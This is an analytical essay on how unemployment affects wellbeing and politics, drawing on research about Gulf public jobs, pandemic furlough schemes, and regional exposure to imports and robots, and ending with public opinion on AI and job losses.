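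Young citizens often prefer waiting for a public post to taking a private job, so Chan and colleagues regard much of the region's youth unemployment as voluntary. Someone waiting for a ministry job is in a very different position from a weaver in Marienthal. If the job is likely to come, he may feel much like the unemployed German men with good prospects, who were almost as satisfied as men in secure work. There is little evidence on how these young people feel while they wait, or on whether they mind less because their friends are waiting too.

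The queue does show that people want more than just any job. Ennis, who studies young Omanis at work, found that many had little sense of belonging in their own country's private sector. According to Chatham House, about 15 percent of Omani citizens, and more than 30 percent of the young, were unemployed in 2014. On the simplest version of the norm effect, such widespread unemployment should have made joblessness easier to accept.

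### When the state stopped hiring

According to Hertog, most public demonstrations in the Gulf over the past decade or two have had economic motives, and the demonstrators typically asked for government jobs or for help getting better-paid private ones. Even the 2011 Bahrain uprising, which mainly aimed to change the regime, drew on a long tradition of protest by unemployed and underemployed young people.

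The fall in oil prices in 2014 made the arrangement harder to afford, but it had begun to fail earlier because the number of young citizens kept growing. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog 2025) describes those shut out of government jobs as a new social class and argues that their exclusion helps to explain unrest since the late 2000s. Governments in the poorer Gulf states largely stopped adding posts but let existing employees keep theirs, and this hurt people who had not yet been hired. In Bahrain in 2022, more than a third of citizens in private-sector jobs earned less than 350 dinars ($930) a month.

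Chan and colleagues report that when governments also cut subsidies on necessities and people objected, they often responded with repression. Oman, facing a projected deficit of 9 percent of GDP in 2019, raised fees for foreigners and took other steps to favour citizens looking for work, according to AGSI, a research institute in Washington. Richer states could use money to manage the problem for longer. The Emirates set aside about $6.5 billion to place 75,000 citizens in private jobs between 2021 and 2025, or roughly $87,000 a job, according to AGSIW's *The Bread and Butter Issues of Jobs and Taxes in the Gulf*.

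Public jobs don't always bring unrest, and may help prevent it. In *Numbers Increasing Dependency Decreasing*, Winckler (2024) closely connects the Gulf monarchies' stability, compared with Libya, Algeria and Iraq, which also have oil, to the monarchies' policies on employment and foreign labour. The other three countries have had wars and far less oil money per citizen, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the jobs. Both accounts could still be right, because a promise of work may keep people quiet while the state keeps it and leave young people angry when the state stops.

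Some of that anger is about income rather than work. ERF's *The Political Realities of Economic Reform in the Gulf Monarchies* (2017) argues that no government there can push modestly skilled citizens into private jobs while private wages stay so low. Hertog proposes topping up those wages from public funds. Cutting Bahrain's public payroll by a tenth would free about 140 million dinars a year, or 1,400 dinars for each of the roughly 100,000 Bahrainis in private work. If such a scheme ended the protests, that would be good evidence that people had wanted the income more than the government jobs.

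### What money bought and what the job added

Money mattered in both places, but only the camp experiment shows its effect without a job. There it made people more satisfied with their lives but did little for their mood. Women also felt they had more say at home, whether or not they worked for the money. No Gulf state has run an equivalent test by paying some citizens a ministry salary without requiring them to work.

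A job needn't have much market value to help. No company would have paid the refugees to count their neighbours, and as Hussam and colleagues point out, they could have organised something similar for themselves, but they hadn't. They seem to have valued, in part, having an employer who wanted the task done and checked the sheets. The researchers had also told them that aid organisations would use the data to improve services, which gave them a reason to think the work useful. A man in an overstaffed government office may have no such reason, and there are no good data on whether he feels useful. If automation led governments to create jobs on a large scale, how much those jobs helped would depend largely on whether they were more like the refugees' work or the office job.

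Dependence on one payer harmed people in both places, though on very different terms. The camps' few jobs came mostly from aid organisations, and more than half of the workers would have given up money to keep working. An employer could easily exploit these workers, which is why Hussam and colleagues think minimum wages may matter most where the law leaves people with few options. Gulf citizens could hold out for a wage well above the market's because they had a claim on the oil money, but that claim depended on the budget and the government's favour. More than half of Bahrain's public wage bill goes on defence and security, where nearly all the jobs go to Sunnis, and many Shia citizens were shut out of state jobs long before the money ran short. After 2011, the opposition movement that had spoken for many of the excluded was forced out of formal politics. The payer could choose whom to employ,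 and the people it passed over had little work to withhold in protest. Automation could put many more people in that position.

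## Pandemic layoffs and furlough: joblessness without blame

In spring 2020, governments closed workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19, and millions of people stopped working within weeks. Britons' total weekly working hours fell by a fifth, from 1,052 million in February to 841 million in April, according to official figures in *Psychological detachment from work predicts mental wellbeing of working-age adults*. American unemployment rose from under 4 percent to almost 15 percent over the same two months.

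When the law closed a restaurant during the pandemic, nobody could reasonably call its waiters lazy for being out of work. A displaced American worker quoted in *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps* said "it feels like you have permission" to be unemployed. Unemployed European men seem to gain that permission when they reach pension age, and their mental health improves. If blame causes most of the harm of unemployment, losing a job in 2020 should have hurt much less than usual.

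Several other things changed during the pandemic, though. Many people kept most of their pay or received raised benefits, and many expected their old jobs back. Those who still went to work risked infection. All of this would shrink the wellbeing gap between people with and without jobs even if the work norm stayed just as strong. Lockdown could have narrowed or widened the gap, since it also spoiled the free time of people who had plenty of it. A small gap in 2020 is therefore hard to interpret, but a large one would count against the view that the harm is mostly shame.

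### Half the stigma

People judged the unemployed less harshly during the pandemic than before it. In November 2018, 260 Australians read a short description of a fictional person and rated that person's character, including whether he or she would make a good worker. The descriptions differed only in one randomly assigned sentence, which said the person was either unemployed or a sales assistant in a department store. *Unemployment, Employability and COVID19* (Suomi, Schofield and Butterworth, 2020) repeated the exercise with 670 people in May and June 2020. Averaged over fourteen measures, the unemployed character scored 0.57 points below the employed one before the pandemic and 0.26 points below during it. The description gave no reason for the unemployment in either year.

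The rise in unemployment is too small to explain a change that large. Australia's effective unemployment rate rose from 5.4 to 11.7 percent, which in Clark's formula would reduce the shame of unemployment by about 7 percent, while the gap in ratings fell by 54 percent. These figures measure different things, and because only about 65 people read each version in 2018, the true fall in the gap could be much smaller. Still, people seem to care much more about why someone is out of work than about how many others are.

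The government doubled unemployment benefit and stopped making recipients report to the welfare office, and Suomi and colleagues think this too may have softened opinion. Oddly, on the measure of guilt and shame, ratings of the unemployed stayed the same, and the difference arose because participants now thought people with jobs ought to feel more ashamed.

Even at the height of the lockdown, when the cause of mass unemployment was widely reported, Australians still thought less of an unemployed stranger than of a shop assistant. We don't know whether the extra sympathy for unemployed people lasted, because the researchers measured it only once, early in the crisis. They called for a repeat of the study after the crisis had eased.

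### A contract without any work

The British furlough scheme paid up to 80 percent of the wages of employees who remained employed but did not work. It ran from March 2020 to September 2021, according to *Pre-pandemic socio-economic status and changes in employment during the first lockdown*. Furloughed workers had a contract and most of their pay but no hours, an arrangement that had hardly existed before.

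A team led by the Cambridge sociologist Brendan Burchell compared the GHQ-12 answers of 7,149 people. In May 2020, 58 percent of people who had lost their jobs were at risk of poor mental health, compared with 28 percent of full-time workers, 27 percent of furloughed workers and 30 percent of those whose hours had dropped from full-time to part-time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Furlough stemmed the tide of poor mental health during UK lockdown*. These comparisons account for household income.

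The researchers explained the result with Jahoda's latent functions of work, but that explanation doesn't fit furlough very well. Furloughed workers had lost their colleagues, timetable and tasks, yet they were doing as well as people who had kept as many of the three as lockdown allowed.

The 58 percent probably overstates the effect of job loss, because people who lost their jobs may already have been in worse shape. *The Impact of Reduced Working Hours and Furlough Policies* (Wang, Kamerāde and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by comparing people's scores in April 2020 with their own scores before the pandemic. Men who had left or lost their jobs got clearly worse. Men on furlough, on shorter hours or still working full-time hardly changed, and the differences between those three groups could be due to chance. Women got worse whatever their work situation, almost as much with a job as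 without one, and the hours they spent on housework and childcare did not explain it.

For men, then, keeping the contract mattered more than keeping the hours. Neither made a detectable difference for women that April, but only about 7 percent of the sample had left or lost work, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If there really was no difference among women, the gap between those with and without jobs closed because employed women felt worse.

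Swedish evidence fits the results for men. In *Job loss and job instability during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Blomqvist, Högnäs and colleagues found that losing a job or working somewhere that was cutting staff was associated with worse mental health, while furlough did not seem to be. But *Predictors of psychological well-being during imposed prolonged absence from work* reports that furloughed workers were at higher risk of poor mental health than people who kept working. It puts the number of furloughed British jobs at 11.7 million.

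German workers on short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*, did somewhat worse than other workers. Under this scheme, the state supports firms that cut hours instead of staff. The number of people on it rose from 440,000 in February 2020 to almost 6 million in April. *Does Worker Well-Being Adapt to a Pandemic?* (Schmidtke, Hetschko and colleagues, 2023) followed workers every month through a phone app. By the second month of lockdown, life satisfaction had fallen about 2 points more among short-time workers than among others, on a scale from 0 to 100, and job satisfaction about 6 points more. The paper cites an earlier estimate that becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 5 points for women and 8 for men. Short-time work therefore lowered life satisfaction perhaps a quarter to two fifths as much as unemployment does, though the two figures come from different studies.

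Schmidtke and colleagues suspect that insecurity was the reason, since a firm that puts its staff on short time is usually in trouble. This fits the British data, in which about half of furloughed employees thought the scheme did too little for their job security, and those who felt less secure were more anxious. Unlike many European schemes, the British one did not bar employers from dismissing the workers they were being paid to keep. A contract seems to protect people to the extent that they expect to keep their jobs.

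### How little work is enough

Before the pandemic, Burchell's group had asked how many hours of paid work a person needs for good mental health. *A shorter working week for everyone*, by Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, used a fixed-effects model to estimate how people's GHQ-12 scores changed when they went from no paid work to a little. The data covered about 85,000 people from Understanding Society, the survey Howley and Knight also used in their neighbourhood study. Scores run from 0 to 36, and higher scores mean better mental health. Standard errors are in brackets.

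| Weekly hours | Gain for unemployed men | Gain for unemployed women |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 1.11 (0.47) | 0.93 (0.33) |
| 8 to 16 | 0.93 (0.36) | 1.09 (0.27) |
| 16 to 20 | 1.45 (0.46) | 1.06 (0.24) |
| 20 to 24 | 0.91 (0.49) | 1.05 (0.25) |

Women benefit about as much from one day of work a week as from three. Men's figures vary more, and the gain at 24 to 28 hours is 2.02, so it is unclear whether one day gives men all of the benefit or only half. Among people already in work, wellbeing varied little across working weeks of one day to 48 hours. Wang and colleagues report that a follow-up study found the same threshold of about one day a week across the European Union.

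Eight hours of work a week leave the other six days as empty as before, so a fuller timetable is an unlikely explanation. But they do let a person say "I work at the garden centre" when somebody asks. Furlough is the extreme case, because furloughed workers did no hours and could still name an employer. Both results seem to reflect status more than activity. Results from the refugee camp, where the job was about as short, were more mixed, with wellbeing falling a little on each day away from work.

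One caveat to the British hours data is that people may take small jobs when their mood is already improving. A small job may also cheer people up because it often leads to a bigger one. Men who were out of the labour force, many of them ill, showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours, although women in that position gained 0.83 points from the first eight.

Kamerāde told the University of Cambridge that if there is too little work for everyone, "we will have to rethink current norms" and share out the hours. These figures make the idea more plausible than it sounds. If machines took four fifths of the work, what remained could still give one day a week to everyone who now works five. But the estimates hold household income constant, and nearly everybody's income depends on how many hours they work, so sharing the work would help only if people had another source of income.

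### Did losing a job hurt less than before?

The studies that compare 2020 with earlier years disagree. The German phone-app survey also followed unemployed people. According to the project's final report, DFG's *The impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on different facets of the well-being*, the pandemic affected most groups in much the same way. Where the unemployed and the employed differed, the reported wellbeing of the unemployed rose relative to that of the employed during the pandemic.

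In a yearly Australian survey of 2,000 people, the unemployed scored nine points higher on wellbeing in 2020 than in 2019, on a scale where the national average is about 75. Deakin University's *Disadvantaged groups felt better about themselves in 2020* (2022) attributes the rise mainly to money, since the unemployment benefit had gone from about $500 to $1,100 a fortnight. By May 2021 the government had cut the benefit back below the poverty line, and the wellbeing of the unemployed had fallen to its old level or lower.

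In Britain, by contrast, the wellbeing gap between unemployed and employed people widened between April and September 2020 after narrowing for a decade, according to What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing and employment* (2021).

The findings disagree partly because they cover different groups. The Australian average covers all of the unemployed, including people who had been out of work for years. Those people had a good year in 2020, with their income suddenly doubled and no forms to fill in. People who had just lost a job fared worse. *Job Loss Due to COVID-19* cites Australian data in which those unemployed because of the pandemic had up to 8.4 times the comparison group's odds of high distress. The average would also rise if the newly unemployed, though upset, were still happier than the long-term unemployed. Some of the nine points may be noise, since the sample of 2,000 included so few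 unemployed people.

Furlough may explain the British result. Most people whose work disappeared kept their contracts, so they weren't counted as unemployed. Those who were counted had often lost a job that their employer could have kept open at the state's expense, and that loss is harder to blame on the virus. If this explanation is right, joblessness in Britain was less free of blame than it looked.

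For a few weeks, losing a job may even have been a relief. *COVID-19 employment shocks and safety net expansion* (Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot, 2024) describes a Canadian study by Schieman and colleagues in which people laid off early in the pandemic were less distressed than people who kept working. Some of them called it a "forced vacation", and most thought they would soon be back. By May, they were no longer less distressed. Similarly, *Effects of the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (Furlough) on Lifestyle Health-Related Behaviors*, a small study of 91 British lorry drivers, found that anxiety fell among those on furlough and returned to its earlier level once they were driving again.

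### The same excuse, with and without money

The best evidence for separating the effects of blame from those of money comes from American shops and restaurants. Schneider and colleagues surveyed 15,219 current and recent employees of 136 large chains between April and October 2020. They compared people who had lost their jobs with people still working for the same company. Those without jobs were less happy by about a third of a standard deviation and more distressed by about a quarter. In pooled studies of ordinary unemployment, the differences are 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. So job loss hurt people roughly as much as usual, even though hardly anyone could be blamed for it that year and staying at work meant serving customers in a pandemic.

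Congress had added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July, but state offices were slow, and only 27 percent of those laid off or furloughed had received anything when they answered the survey. People with benefits and people still waiting for them had the same excuse for being out of work, but on a three-point scale of happiness, those with benefits were 0.13 points below people still working, and those waiting were 0.32 below. People whose benefits matched their old pay did about as well as those still working in happiness, distress, sleep and general health.

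The findings on distress are less clear. Schneider and colleagues write that receiving benefits fully offset the distress, but in their estimates recipients as a group were 0.95 points more distressed than people in work, and not clearly better off than those still waiting for benefits. The results also call for caution because workers whose benefits covered all of their pay had mostly earned very little, so they had less to lose, and because doing as well as someone working as a cashier in April 2020 is a low standard.

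Still, the result for happiness is hard to reconcile with the idea that shame causes most of the harm. The people waiting for a cheque had a very good excuse for not working, and they were miserable. In the refugee camp, by contrast, money without work did little to improve people's mood. One likely reason for the difference is that refugees received rations and paid no rent, while an American waiter with no income still had to pay April's rent.

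### When the old job isn't coming back

The biggest difference between pandemic layoffs and automation is that workers laid off in the pandemic had a prospect of returning to their jobs. Wang and colleagues describe a small study by McKenna and Fryer of factory workers laid off for a fixed seven weeks. These men drew benefits like other unemployed people, yet their mental health was much better than that of men who had lost their jobs for good. They spent the time travelling, playing sport and seeing friends.

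*Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes et al., 2024), which draws on the German phone survey, also found that unemployment harmed life satisfaction most when people thought they were unlikely to find another job. When they expected to find one, some things improved, such as satisfaction with leisure. The project also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in samples of participants' hair. *Das „German Job Search Panel“* (Stephan, Hetschko et al., 2023) reports that among people who had been out of work for some time, cortisol was higher in those who rated their chances of finding a job as poor. Levels were highest while people still had jobs but knew they might soon lose them. Because they were not yet unemployed, that stress is unlikely to have been a response to being blamed for unemployment.

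Furlough can't be copied for workers whose jobs no longer exist. It protected people because their contract was a believable promise of work, but a contract with a firm that has automated the work promises only money. Furloughing these workers could also do harm. *Job policies that offer generous unemployment benefits create more happiness for everyone*, an article in The Conversation, argued even in 2020 that furlough ties people to jobs that may not survive, and that generous benefits for the unemployed serve wellbeing better. That argument is much stronger when the cause of joblessness is permanent.

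The drop in stigma during the pandemic could partly carry over to automation. It came quickly, without a new generation or decades of high unemployment, because everyone could see the cause. A law that closes every restaurant on the same day gives people no reason to blame a waiter for losing his job. Automation is a less convincing excuse because it takes some jobs in an office and leaves others, so people can ask why one worker didn't retrain or why another was the one let go.

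Of the protections people had during the pandemic, money should carry over best to mass automation, because people owe rent whether or not their jobs are coming back. But governments could afford benefits equal to full pay partly because they paid them only briefly. The American supplement lasted about four months, and Australia began to cut its doubled benefit after about five. Voters in neither country had to decide whether to pay people most of a wage for the rest of their working lives.

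## Regions hit by robots and imports: what job loss did to politics

If joblessness became less shameful as it spread, people without work might live quietly on whatever income they had and ask little of the government. Or, having stopped blaming themselves, they might blame the firms that replaced them and the politicians who allowed it. The political scientist Murray Edelman took low turnout as a sign that voters were satisfied, but people can also withdraw from politics out of resignation, as they did in Marienthal.

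During the Depression, the Austrian villagers withdrew from politics, but unemployed Germans tended to vote for extreme parties, both Communist and Nazi, according to early research reviewed in *Climate of Hate*, a study of the German far right. Later researchers confirmed this for the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not for 1930. Better evidence comes from economists who compared regions where imports or robots replaced many workers with regions where they replaced few.

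### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied American elections after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from about 5 percent in 2000 to 15 percent in 2010. The economists measured how exposed each local labour market was by adding up its industries:

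local exposure = sum of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports in that industry)

A town that made furniture was more exposed to Chinese imports than one that made cement. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, so the economists used only the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity to export, which they estimated from China's sales to other rich countries. Exposed areas lost more jobs than others, and more of their residents became unemployed, left the labour force or claimed benefits.

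The table compares a district more exposed than three quarters of all districts with one more exposed than only a quarter.

| Outcome | Period | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 |
| Republican share of the vote for Congress | 2002–2010 | −0.5 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins | 2002–2016 | +13.2 |
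| Chance that a moderate Democrat wins | 2002–2016 | −11.3 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 |

Republicans won many more seats without winning more votes overall, apparently because they gained in close districts and lost ground in safe ones. The vote-share estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the result for conservative Republicans is significant only at the 10 percent level. Autor and his co-authors call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

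The direction of the change depended on a county's racial makeup. In counties with a White majority, conservative Republicans gained. In other counties, a liberal Democrat's chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats. The economists warn that splitting the data like this makes chance findings more likely. If the difference is real, similar job losses made voters in both kinds of county less moderate, not politically passive.

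The reaction also came late. Republicans did not gain seats in districts exposed to import competition until 2010, nine years after China joined the World Trade Organization, though those districts' representatives had already become more willing to vote for protectionist bills. Someone looking only at which party won in 2008 could have concluded that voters had accepted the loss of their factories.

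The rise in turnout is large compared with the average increase of 3.3 points over the same years, and it counts against the prediction that job loss leads to political quiet. But it is limited evidence about the unemployed, because the data cover only registered voters and so miss people who moved away or never registered. The data also don't show whether the extra voters had lost their jobs or were neighbours who still had theirs.

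### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, used a similar method on 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They estimated how many robots each region's industries had installed from the mix of industries the region had before robots spread. Because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be more likely to support mainstream parties, they predicted robot use in each country from what the same industries had installed in other countries.

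Radical-right parties, such as the Sweden Democrats, gained 1.8 percentage points where exposure was one standard deviation higher. Their average share in the sample was only 5.7 percent.

Anelli and his colleagues also looked at individuals, for whom a person's current job is a misleading guide to exposure. A car worker who loses his job to a robot and finds work cleaning a restaurant now has a job that is hard to automate, yet he is exactly the person the study is about. So they estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held in the early 1990s:

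individual exposure = national growth in robots × sum of (probability of holding each job × how easily a machine could do it)

In a study of about 98,000 voters, one standard deviation more exposure to automation raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points when exposure was based on experts' judgments of how easily machines could do each job, and by 1.3 points when it was based on workers' own opinions. Bocconi University, where the study's three economists work, reports that in the final version of the paper, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.

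The individual results have a weakness that the regional ones lack. Everyone voting in the same national election faced the same growth in robots, so the comparison is largely between people with different levels of education and between men and women. Less-educated men may like these parties for other reasons. When the economists controlled for current occupation and values such as views on gay rights, the larger estimate fell by about a quarter. The published paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), reports that the effect also remains after controlling for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

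### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had decided the 2016 American presidential election. They estimated how many robots per thousand workers each local labour market had gained between 2011 and 2015, then compared Trump's results there with those of Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012. A recent local slump could have affected both robot use and votes, so they predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1980.

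One more robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.1. This implies a difference of 0.9 points between a county at the 25th percentile of exposure and one at the 75th. The economists also tried using robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in America, but with all the controls included, this gave an estimate of 6.8 with a standard error of 5.9, which is too imprecise to be useful.

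They then calculated what would have happened if exposure to robots had hardly risen in those four years. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote, and without that state she would have lost the election. The true effect of robots could easily be half the estimate, so the calculation doesn't establish that they decided the election. Autor and his co-authors calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both calculations could be right, because Trump won each state by less than 0.8 points and many small changes could have reversed the results.

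The federal bailout of Detroit's carmakers could also explain this result. Carmakers use more robots than other manufacturers, and Romney had opposed the bailout. If voters in car-making areas held that against him in 2012 and returned to the Republicans four years later, the numbers would look much the same even if nobody had reacted to robots. This study gives the weakest evidence of the three, though its result is in the same direction as the European one.

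### Unemployment, status or fear

None of these regional results shows that the people who lost their jobs were the ones who changed their votes. The European survey gives some evidence on this, because it records whether voters had jobs. The table compares each group with people out of the labour force who had the same exposure to robots and similar values. The first column shows how much more likely the group was to have voted for the radical right, and the second shows how much more nationalist its chosen party was.

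| Group | Radical-right vote, percentage points | Nationalism of chosen party |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers | +4.8 | +0.01 |
| Service workers | +2.2 | −0.01 |
| Unemployed | +1.8 | −0.14 |
| Clerks | +0.2 | 0.00 |
| Managers | −1.4 | +0.02 |
| Social and cultural professionals | −2.7 | −0.23 |

Factory workers who still had jobs were more likely to vote for the radical right than the unemployed were. The unemployed also spread their votes more widely across parties, and on average they chose less nationalist ones than any other group except social and cultural professionals, such as teachers. The comparison is imperfect because the survey asked how people had voted in the last election, when some of the unemployed still had work. It also leaves out nonvoters.

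Another check supports the idea that fear matters. When Anelli and his colleagues measured exposure by the jobs people actually held, which excluded everyone without work, the effect was about as large as before. More exposed people were less likely to have a permanent contract, thought they were more likely to lose their jobs within a year, felt anxious more often and were less satisfied with their lives. In Germany, rising unemployment lowered the satisfaction of employees who could be dismissed but not that of tenured public servants.

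Robots can also frighten people without raising unemployment much. According to German research that Anelli and his colleagues cite, robots destroyed factory jobs but new service jobs made up for them. The main losers included young people, who found fewer factory openings.

Status is harder to separate from fear. Anelli and his colleagues cite the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that less-educated men felt their standing in society had fallen between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who placed themselves low were more likely to support the radical right. PsyPost's *Job insecurity can alter a person's political attitudes* reports a similar finding by the psychologist Eva Selenko, that people with insecure jobs already felt less like part of the working population. Those who felt this most were less in favour of treating different groups equally, though they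 had not moved left or right.

Where the work norm was under strain, many voters preferred politicians who promised to restore work. Trump barely mentioned technology but pledged to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing. Radical-right parties in Europe praised the traditional family, headed by a man with a stable, well-paid job. Neither campaigned to make unemployment respectable, though voters also had other reasons to choose them.

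### Whom people blame

Even without mass unemployment, many jobless people see causes outside themselves. In a 2014 American survey that Frey and his co-authors cite, 66 percent of jobless adults aged 25 to 54 who were able to work gave a lack of good jobs as a reason for not working. Their own lack of education or skills was a reason for 42 percent, technology for 35 percent and jobs going overseas for 32 percent. People could give several reasons, so many presumably blamed both themselves and the economy.

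People also don't always blame job losses on whoever made the decision. Anelli and his colleagues describe an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants had to propose layoffs at a company. Participants chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was an unspecified restructuring. Anelli and his colleagues also cite research which found that people wanted protection from imports even when technology had caused the job losses. A displaced worker who stops feeling ashamed might therefore blame foreigners rather than the owners of the machines.

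In the European study, mainstream left parties lost votes where exposure to automation was higher, and the protectionist left made no clear gain, even though workers at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. The economists suggest that voters no longer believed promises of redistribution, and that unions had become too weak to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says the team was collecting data to test the union explanation.

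### Voting and giving up

People can also blame the system and do nothing about it. In *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (2024) tested two theories of how people respond when they lose control of their lives. One is that they fight to regain it, for instance by joining protests. The other is that they learn effort is useless and withdraw. A combined version predicts a burst of effort in the first months, followed by withdrawal.

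The psychologists surveyed 1,055 Poles, of whom 854 completed both parts of the questionnaire. They compared working people with people who had been unemployed for up to three months, four to twelve months, and more than a year. Participants said whether they would sign a petition, join a boycott, attend a legal demonstration, take part in an illegal strike or protest in some other way. They also rated fifteen explanations of unemployment, which blamed the unemployed themselves, the economic system or powerful groups such as governments and international corporations.

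Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy* that the longer people had been unemployed, the less control they felt they had and the less willing they were to protest. They also identified less with their country but were more inclined to blame governments and corporations. Soral and colleagues found almost no support for the theory that people fight back, even early in unemployment.

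This is the clearest evidence that one person can fit both predictions, blaming the government and staying at home. To illustrate outward blame, Soral gave Serwis Naukowy UW, the University of Warsaw's science news service, the example of a jobseeker who says that corporations overlook Poles because they can pay workers from across the eastern border less. A party could win such a person's vote even if that person never joined a march.

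The survey can't show that unemployment caused the withdrawal, because the respondents at each stage were different people, and people who give up easily may stay unemployed longer. It also measured willingness to protest, not actual protest. Its questions about blame concerned the unemployed in general, so a respondent could call other unemployed people lazy without feeling ashamed themselves.

Research on turnout comes closer to testing whether widespread joblessness changes behaviour. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* (2014) that more Americans voted when unemployment was high. That could be true even if the unemployed did not vote, but Matthew Incantalupo studied them directly and found that they became more likely to vote as unemployment around them rose.

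Aytaç, Rau and Stokes reached a compatible result in *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (2020), using large surveys and an experiment with unemployed Americans. Being unemployed made people less likely to vote, but the effect was smaller when unemployment was high. The norm effect is the same pattern in wellbeing. They argue that when unemployment is high, challengers blame the government for it and the unemployed become angry enough to vote, whereas when it is low, campaigns ignore it and the unemployed become depressed and blame themselves.

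On this account, a change in blame matters only if someone campaigns on it. That may help explain the Polish result, since unemployment in Poland was fairly low in the years before the war in Ukraine and politicians had less reason to talk about job loss. It also suggests that displaced workers would be quietest early in a period of automation, while they were still a small minority.

### What this means for stability

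The regional studies give little reason to expect that mass automation would leave people content. Where jobs were lost to imports or robots, more people voted, moderates lost, or voters moved towards parties that attacked the existing order, depending on the study. Europeans exposed to robots or imports were less satisfied with their governments and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

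In these studies, job loss changed elections, but no government fell to a revolt. Frey and his co-authors recall the English workers who smashed machines in 1779 and again in 1811–13, when most workers could not vote and so had fewer options. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain grew by 46 percent while real wages grew by only 14 percent. In twentieth-century America, machines also replaced telephone operators and dock workers, but most workers could move to better-paid jobs. The economists conclude that resistance depends on how widely people share in the gains.

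Colantone points out that import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots are usually successful, so a government could tax and share the money they make. Paying it out as a dependable income should help calm voters if they are reacting to the fear of losing a job, but it may help less if they are reacting to lost status.

All of these shocks were also small next to mass automation. The average European region added fewer than eight robots a year for every 100,000 workers, and most voters everywhere still had jobs. If fear among the employed drives much of the reaction, political anger might peak midway through mass automation, when many people have lost their jobs and most of the rest expect to lose theirs. These data can't show what happens after that, when few people have a job left to lose.

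### If the jobs are in offices

By late 2026, AI had displaced too few workers for election results to show much about how they vote. The studies of imports and robots are therefore the best guide, but they mainly cover factory workers, who differ from office workers in important ways.

Office workers are less geographically concentrated than the factory workers hit by Chinese imports. Autor and his co-authors think those imports affected politics so strongly partly because they hit particular towns and a recognisable group of people. Technology has affected rich cities with many professionals as well as factory towns. Job losses spread over many places may cause less anger in any one of them. In the United States, they may also change the result in fewer seats if many of the people affected live in cities that one party already wins easily.

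Displaced graduates may also move in a different political direction, towards the left, particularly if a left-wing party offers to tax the firms that replaced them. Social and cultural professionals were the group least likely to vote for the radical right in the European data, and in American counties without a White majority the import shock helped liberal Democrats. British research by Gallego and colleagues, which Anelli and his colleagues cite, suggests that technology can change how educated people vote. Graduates in industries that used a lot of computers gained from them and became more likely to vote Conservative. Graduates who lose from AI won't necessarily do the opposite, but the loss will probably affect how they vote.

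It isn't clear whether educated workers will fear automation more than less-skilled workers do. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* gives reasons to expect either. Workers with few skills often do routine tasks that robots can take over. Educated workers read more about automation and its effects on employment, but they may also be better at seeing how it could help them. That reasoning concerns industrial robots, whereas AI can do much of the work that educated people once thought was safe, which strengthens the case for expecting them to be afraid.

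Graduates generally vote more than other people and find it easier to write to a newspaper or organise a campaign, so they might be harder to ignore than the Polish long-term unemployed, at least at first. But AI has so far most affected graduates in their early twenties looking for a first job, and young people vote less than older people. They also have no former colleagues to organise with and no employer to strike against. If they spend years without work, the Polish results suggest that many will go on blaming the companies and the government but become less likely to do anything about it.

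## Public demands on AI governance as jobs are lost

AI had displaced few American workers by late 2026, but most Americans expected it to displace many more. In June, 71 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs.

Among people who expect AI to take jobs, some want governments to slow or restrict it, some want money for those who lose work, and others want governments to keep work available by protecting jobs, retraining people or creating new posts. Many want all of these. In *Policy interventions for the future of work*, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner used a similar division in a survey of 1,035 Australians and found that those who worried about displacement supported a broad mix of policies.

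If being out of work hurts less once it becomes the norm, public demands on AI governance could fade as more people lose their jobs, because people who feel less ashamed of not working may ask less of their government. This could be good or bad, depending on why they ask for less.

### What people say they want

Many people want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76 percent against 54). In May, 71 percent of respondents to an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) had said AI was developing too fast. In a January poll of lower-wage workers, 70 percent said they would halt work on AI if it might wipe out large numbers of jobs (Axios, 2026, *Most lower-wage workers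 think AI threatens their jobs*).

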